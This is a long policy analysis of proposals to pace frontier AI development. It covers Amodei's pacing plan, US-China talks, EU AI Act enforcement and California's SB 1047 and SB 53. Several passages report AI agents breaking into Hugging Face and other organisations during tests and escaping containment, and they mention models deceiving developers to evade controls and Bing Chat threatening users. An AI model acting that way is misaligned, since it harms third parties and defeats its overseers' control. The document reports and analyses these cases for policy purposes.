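Musk wrote "Dario is right", but his later comments suggest that he meant something different. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent some premature releases but would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

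### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea within three days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was hostile for the opposite reason. It saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America's monopoly.

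Both governments nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. A reporting channel can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit the training or release of AI models.

Amodei had described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also wanted to keep advanced chips away from China so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Peter Salib (2026) doubts that China would accept this combination. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he argues that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to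 get a mutual deal.

The New Indian Express describes a model of the AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the country behind uses the time to catch up. In the model, that country stops when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If this is right, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing may do more to bring about a joint slowdown than export controls, although export controls might still protect the American lead if there is no deal. The model can't show how Chinese leaders actually weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of falling behind.

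### What had followed by December

Congress passed no pacing law in the autumn, but the White House accord of 29 September encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic began working with some. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises them as mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a power for regulators to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. That last power would give the United States something close to an approval regime.

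The speed limit, the newest part, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model before using it to help build the next one, so that people had time to study it. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

A six-week delay is much shorter than the six months the 2023 signatories wanted, but a company actually carried it out. Its competitors didn't stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

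### Cheating, rivals and motives

Critics have doubted since the first letter that anyone could verify a pause. The New Indian Express compares pacing AI development with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

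Amodei's answer, at least for American companies, is embedded evaluators, who watch from inside as bank supervisors do. This is a good answer in principle, but thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. No evaluator of this kind is working in a Chinese lab, so an international pause would need either similar inspectors there or some way of monitoring computing power remotely. The employees asked in July for tools to pace the whole frontier because, they conceded, these don't exist yet.

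A pause rewards developers who cheat or refuse to join. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. He argues that a law should bind every American frontier company, including the unwilling ones, and that export controls should protect the lead over China. thezvi thinks this lead is larger than Amodei allows and the problem is manageable. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would still refuse, China isn't his main reason for opposing one.

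Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would stifle new competitors. It also alleges that METR, an evaluation group Amodei favours, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam has a related worry about officials. He complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the people who would hold the kill switch.

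Amodei concedes part of this. He says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and victims to keep their right to sue. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for the opposite. Commercial interest also can't explain why tens of thousands of people with no stake in Anthropic signed the 2025 statement.

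Still, the objection has force about the details, because Anthropic may be right that the industry should slow down and still propose checkpoints that suit its own models. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives, but he doesn't want the leading company to decide how fast everyone may go.

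## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union can already block a model whose safeguards are too weak, a power that Amodei wants an American regulator to have. The EU's power comes from the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in Europe and to fine a developer that refuses. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent companies many questions but had not announced any restrictions or fines.

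### How the Act came to cover models

In April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by their use. Developers of software that screens job applicants would have heavy duties, and developers of spam filters almost none. A general-purpose model, which can do both jobs and thousands of others, didn't fit this scheme. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore proposed separate duties for the developers of these models, then called "foundation models". The member states' governments still had to agree.

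In November 2023, the three largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, circulated a joint paper asking for codes of conduct instead of binding duties for foundation models, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Under the proposal, developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, Agence Europe reported. The governments argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", as quoted by TechInformed, and that the Act should not regulate the technology itself.

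The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for this position. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. A group of AI experts opposed it, writing to the German government on 28 November that an AI Act that left out foundation models would be a historic failure.

The three governments' argument is reasonable for hiring software, because an employer can check how the software treats applicants, but it is weaker for a model that can find security flaws. A company that deploys such a model in a help desk has no reason to test its hacking ability and probably couldn't, so if the developer doesn't test it, nobody will before customers have it.

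Negotiators settled on two levels of duty in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have safety duties. The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market (reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*). The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that California chose later. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the EU threshold in about 29 days.

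GPT-4 was widely believed to be above this threshold at the time, and the European companies' models below it. The compromise therefore put little burden on Mistral and Aleph Alpha at first, which may be why their governments could accept it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

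### What a developer has to do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its training finishes, earlier than customers or independent researchers usually do.

The developer then has to test the model, including by organised attempts to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties, according to Arab48's 2026 article on the Act's enforcement. The Act describes the duties only briefly. Most of the practical detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply.

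A company that signs the chapter writes a framework setting out how it will measure risks and which levels it will accept. For each model, it has to consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimates how likely and severe each one is, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators should test the model too, but the company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

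Before release, the company puts all this into a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company doesn't have to wait for an answer, so the model may already be on sale by the time an official reads an alarming report. Even the American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to object before a new drug could be sold.

After release, the developer has to keep watching the model and report serious incidents. The Code's deadlines depend on the harm:

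- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission could not enforce any of the duties for the first year.

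### The experts who wrote the Code

In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of the Code, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair, later worked on the Carnegie report about California's law. About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, criticised as privileged access.

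The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to an optional list, so signatories were required to assess only catastrophic or near-catastrophic risks. Civil rights campaigners objected. The final version was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that don't sign the Code can expect more questions from the Commission and will have to answer in more detail.

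The chairs had to produce a single text, and EU legislators had already made the main choices in the Act. Their job therefore differed from that of Pielke's honest brokers, and from that of California's expert panel, which advised legislators before they had settled on a law. Some chairs were also known advocates, including Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter. Sharing the work among 13 people and publishing the drafts made it harder for anyone to present a personal preference as the state of the science. Publishing the drafts also gave the companies several chances to object.

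Another group of experts, a 60-member scientific panel provided for by the Act, now advises on enforcement and can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the member states had used their say over the panel's rules to demand national quotas. Every member state gets at least one expert, and 80% of the panel (48 people) must come from the EU or four neighbouring countries. Zenner would have preferred to pick the people with the most experience of testing frontier models, wherever they came from. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, and Bengio is a member of this one too.

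### The powers since August 2026

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from a developer. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers aren't enough, or the scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code.

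Article 93 gives the European Commission the power to stop a release. According to the Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may "where necessary and appropriate" ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, or to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

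A company that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself, without going through 27 national regulators.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand safeguards but doesn't explicitly require one before it can demand a withdrawal. A court might still expect one, since withdrawal is the harsher measure. The Commission can also start with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A developer could agree to a staged release this way and avoid a formal finding against it.

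On its help page for the Act, the European Commission calls informal talks about compliance "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers if these talks fall short.

### What the Commission has used

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, without getting access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable legal powers, had already tested Mythos.

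The July incidents came just before the powers took effect. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. About ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. Those questions covered security, independent evaluation and how the companies monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory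 Powers*. Most of the other requests were about copyright and training data.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, linked the requests to premature release. In an interview covered by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that global competition was so fierce that companies might bring products to market without enough testing. The Commission therefore also sent developers guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model and how much time they need. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

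In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the break-ins. It had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The scientific panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the case affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

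Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were reading the replies.

### Models that are still in testing

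The first case may depend on whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. Some lawyers therefore say the Commission has no authority over the incident. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

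This interpretation covers a model that has already escaped, but gives the Commission no clear way to intervene before then, when intervention would be most useful. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing the models as well as from selling them. If a court accepts this argument, the Act would cover some of the internal use that American laws mostly leave unregulated. Otherwise, a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house and have very few obligations to the Commission.

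### The Omnibus delay

While the model rules were coming into force, the EU postponed another large part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that became law shortly before the duties were due to apply in August 2026. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

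European industry had pressed hard for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause that would also cover the rules for general-purpose models. France and Germany supported a delay for high-risk systems, and the Trump administration and large American technology companies were also hostile to the Act. The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the detailed standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

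In the Omnibus, the Commission agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems but kept the dates for general-purpose models. Citing the package as evidence that Europe retreated from controlling frontier AI is therefore misleading. It did make enforcement harder in one way, because the AI Office must now also supervise products that a developer builds on its own model and AI that is part of very large online platforms.

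Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to 7% of its turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the model rules. The Commission had opened an investigation into Musk's platform X in January after such images, made with its Grok tool, spread there (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The scandal was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and lawmakers could add the ban to a bill that was already moving through the EU institutions.

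### Whether the Commission could stop a release

On paper, the Commission has the strongest standing power over releases of any authority discussed so far. American officials had to stretch export controls to reach Anthropic's models in June, and the White House accord depends on the companies' goodwill. The Commission's power is already in statute, so it doesn't need a new law or the companies' cooperation. Companies must also notify the Commission, so it knows which models are coming.

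The AI Office has few people to do the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models at 36 staff. The Associated Press reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people (KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. A few dozen officials can probably read every safety report from the about ten leading developers, but they could hardly repeat the tests behind them.

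It has also been slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, the Commission asked its detailed questions in October, and formal proceedings will start in December at the earliest. Companies released several new frontier models in those five months. The Commission might act faster in an emergency, since investigating a past incident is less urgent and Article 93 doesn't require a long dialogue first. But this is untested, and officials who had just spent months collecting documents might find it hard to justify withdrawing a popular model within days.

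A withdrawal would also cause trouble with Washington. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and nearly all the models in question are American. This doesn't always deter the Commission, which in July fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But that law deals with market power, and a fine leaves the product on sale. Withdrawing a model would take it away from European companies that had built products on it, and they would complain too.

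Finally, the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. A criminal in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital, and agents that escape from a test in California could do harm even if the model is never launched in Europe. The power would have a wider effect if developers changed a model for everyone to keep their European customers, which they might do if the safeguard costs little. But if the Commission demanded a long delay, a company could launch elsewhere first.

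## California: a vetoed bill and the narrower law that followed

Most leading American developers have their offices in California, so its rules are harder for them to escape than the European Commission's. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden companies to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires companies to publish how they manage such risks.

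### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models that developers made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would only rise with inflation.

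The price condition might have shrunk the bill's reach over time. On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as capable.

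The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

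Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and have the means to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The protocol had to say when the developer would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

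Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of such harm. This ban would also have covered internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. For example, a company that used an unreleased model to write its commercial software would have had to meet the same standard as for a public release.

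The bill let the developer judge the risk itself and send the state attorney general a statement up to 30 days after the release, so no release needed the state's approval. If the attorney general disagreed with the developer's judgment, he could sue. The court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

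The largest fines were for violations that killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $100 million and $300 million if the computing cost $1 billion. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. The clause on court orders didn't require that harm had already occurred, so he could apparently have asked a judge to stop a release in advance.

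The bill would also have required yearly independent audits from January 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Data centre operators would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

### Supporters, opponents and amendments

Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a public letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that people could lose control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction",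 though they did not endorse the bill in that letter.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, which made it easier for a Democratic governor to veto it. Supporters of open models worried that developers who published a model's weights would be held responsible for what other people did with them.

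Wiener made concessions, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. The August amendments replaced a proposed regulatory division with the small board and limited the largest fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. They also required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

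Most of the other opponents didn't change their minds. The Senate had passed an early version 32 to 1. It approved the final, weaker version 30 to 9, after the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, according to the bill's entry in Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only approach might well be justified. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security".

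He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of where people used it or whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument in Brussels a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that once a company has built a dangerous system, nobody can enforce limits on what its users do with it. This is too sweeping for a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it is largely true once the weights are public.

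Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI's abilities were developing.

The first two objections also apply to the law Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue and doesn't distinguish between safe and risky uses either. It differs most from the vetoed bill in requiring less of companies, so Newsom may have cared more about the burden than about which models the bill covered. That would be a defensible position, since covering the wrong model does less damage when the developer has to publish a document than when it has to withhold a product. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), says that he vetoed the bill "amidst industry opposition".

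### The working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three experts to help California develop "suitable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the group's final report and describes its work. Two dozen outside experts, including Bengio, reviewed a draft, which the group put online in March 2025. The group received more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version came out on 17 June.

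By then there was more of the evidence Newsom had asked for. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The group still found that experts disagreed about the most serious dangers, which some thought were decades away and others thought were months away.

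Bommasani and colleagues mainly recommended ways to find out more:

- **Disclosure.** Developers should reveal more about their safety practices, security, testing and training data. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about reducing risks was 31%.
- **Outside testing.** Companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so researchers who test models in good faith should have legal protection.
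- **Whistleblowers.** Lawmakers should consider protecting employees who report dangers even when no one has broken a law. For instance, a company that ignores its own safety policy when it releases a model may not be doing anything illegal.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report a tightly defined set of harms, and users should be able to report voluntarily. The state could widen the definition as it learned more.

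The group also advised lawmakers to use computing power only as a first filter when deciding which developers a law covers. It was even more doubtful about general measures of company size, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could build a very influential model.

Bommasani and colleagues said they were not arguing for or against any particular bill, which makes them sound like honest brokers in Pielke's terms. But they presented their principles as a package, and none of the eight addresses when a state should stop a release. A legislator comparing disclosure with SB 1047's bar would have found a lot about disclosure and very little about the bar. This may be why the report was so useful to both Newsom and Wiener. Newsom could sign a bill based on expert advice, and Wiener could pass part of his programme without reopening the argument he had lost.

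### What SB 53 kept and what it left out

Wiener wrote the group's main ideas into SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Wiener removed a requirement for independent audits before the final votes. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

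| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release | Developer may not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Developer must first publish a report |
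| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop all copies it controls | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Data centres | Operators must identify large customers | No duty |

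SB 53's disclosure, whistleblower and incident rules follow the working group's advice fairly closely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), says that the law adopts "key elements" of the group's report. But the law does not give outside researchers the legal protection that the group wanted. It also assigns the heaviest duties based on computing power and company revenue, although the group had warned about the weaknesses of both measures. As a result, a start-up with a dangerous model but little revenue would have lighter duties than Google.

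SB 53 can hold back a release indirectly. A large developer must write, publish and implement a safety framework, according to the California Legislature's digest of *SB 53*. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway could break the law. But the company chooses the level and can revise the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's own standard too low.

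SB 1047 would also have forbidden a developer from using a model internally if the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish its report before making a new model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It can therefore use the model internally first.

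The two texts also define a reportable incident differently. SB 1047 included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone. SB 53 has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the July incident fits this category.

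### How much evidence is enough

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider dispute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several similar demands. Lofgren and her colleagues told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz opposed new kinds of rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Li, wrote in a 2024 article that evidence of risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

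A good argument for this position is that a rule does some harm even if the danger it addresses is imaginary, and such dangers are easy to invent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that there are no past cases for checking estimates of the risk from human-level AI, so a precise probability may be little more than a guess.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. A clean record can mislead them too, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew. Companies also have a reason not to look for danger, because an engineer's email about a possible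 defect can help the other side in a lawsuit.

They also compare the demand for more proof with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unlabelled calls for caution, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the Lofgren letter.

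The California group used the same two industries as case studies. By 1954 a large American study had found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies' own research agreed, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "Doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on packets. Weak federal regulation then displaced stronger state efforts, much as critics fear that Congress or the president will displace state AI laws. A 1998 settlement over the deception cost the companies at least $200 billion over 25 years, but by then the public had been smoking for decades without the full facts.

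Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for their trade association warned that carbon dioxide could rise by 25% by 2000 and might melt the ice caps. Exxon's scientists later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These cases are strong evidence that companies may hide what they know, but weaker evidence that governments should act before anyone knows much. The tobacco and oil companies had good data on the harm, whereas AI developers may be as uncertain about a future catastrophe as everyone else. The examples are also selective, because people remember the warnings that turned out to be right. Some commenters on the California draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models, which tobacco companies never did. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the motives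 may differ. They use the history to argue for disclosure and independent checks, which it supports much better than it would a ban.

Casper and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by dividing rules into two kinds. "Substantive" rules limit what a developer may do with its system, and "process" rules limit how the developer does it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but say it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

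By this standard, Newsom had an argument against SB 1047's bar on release but not against most of its other provisions. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection would all have produced evidence. The bill would also have let courts compare one developer's safety protocol with another's. Casper and colleagues recommend something similar, and in February 2025 they found it in none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed. Newsom could not veto single clauses in a bill of this kind, so he could not reject the bar on release without rejecting the whole bill, and the state went without the evidence for another year.

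The two sides are closer than they appear. Five people, including Li and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the 2024 article about high standards of evidence and the California report. Yet the report says that policymakers needn't wait for observed harm, just as nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. It too recommends rules that generate evidence.

Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the article's 17 authors, including Li and Percy Liang, had business affiliations that the article did not list. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but without details. Liang was a senior adviser on the California report. This doesn't make the report wrong, and its recommendations would burden the industry more than the status quo did, but politicians who rely on expert advice should know who might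 gain from it.

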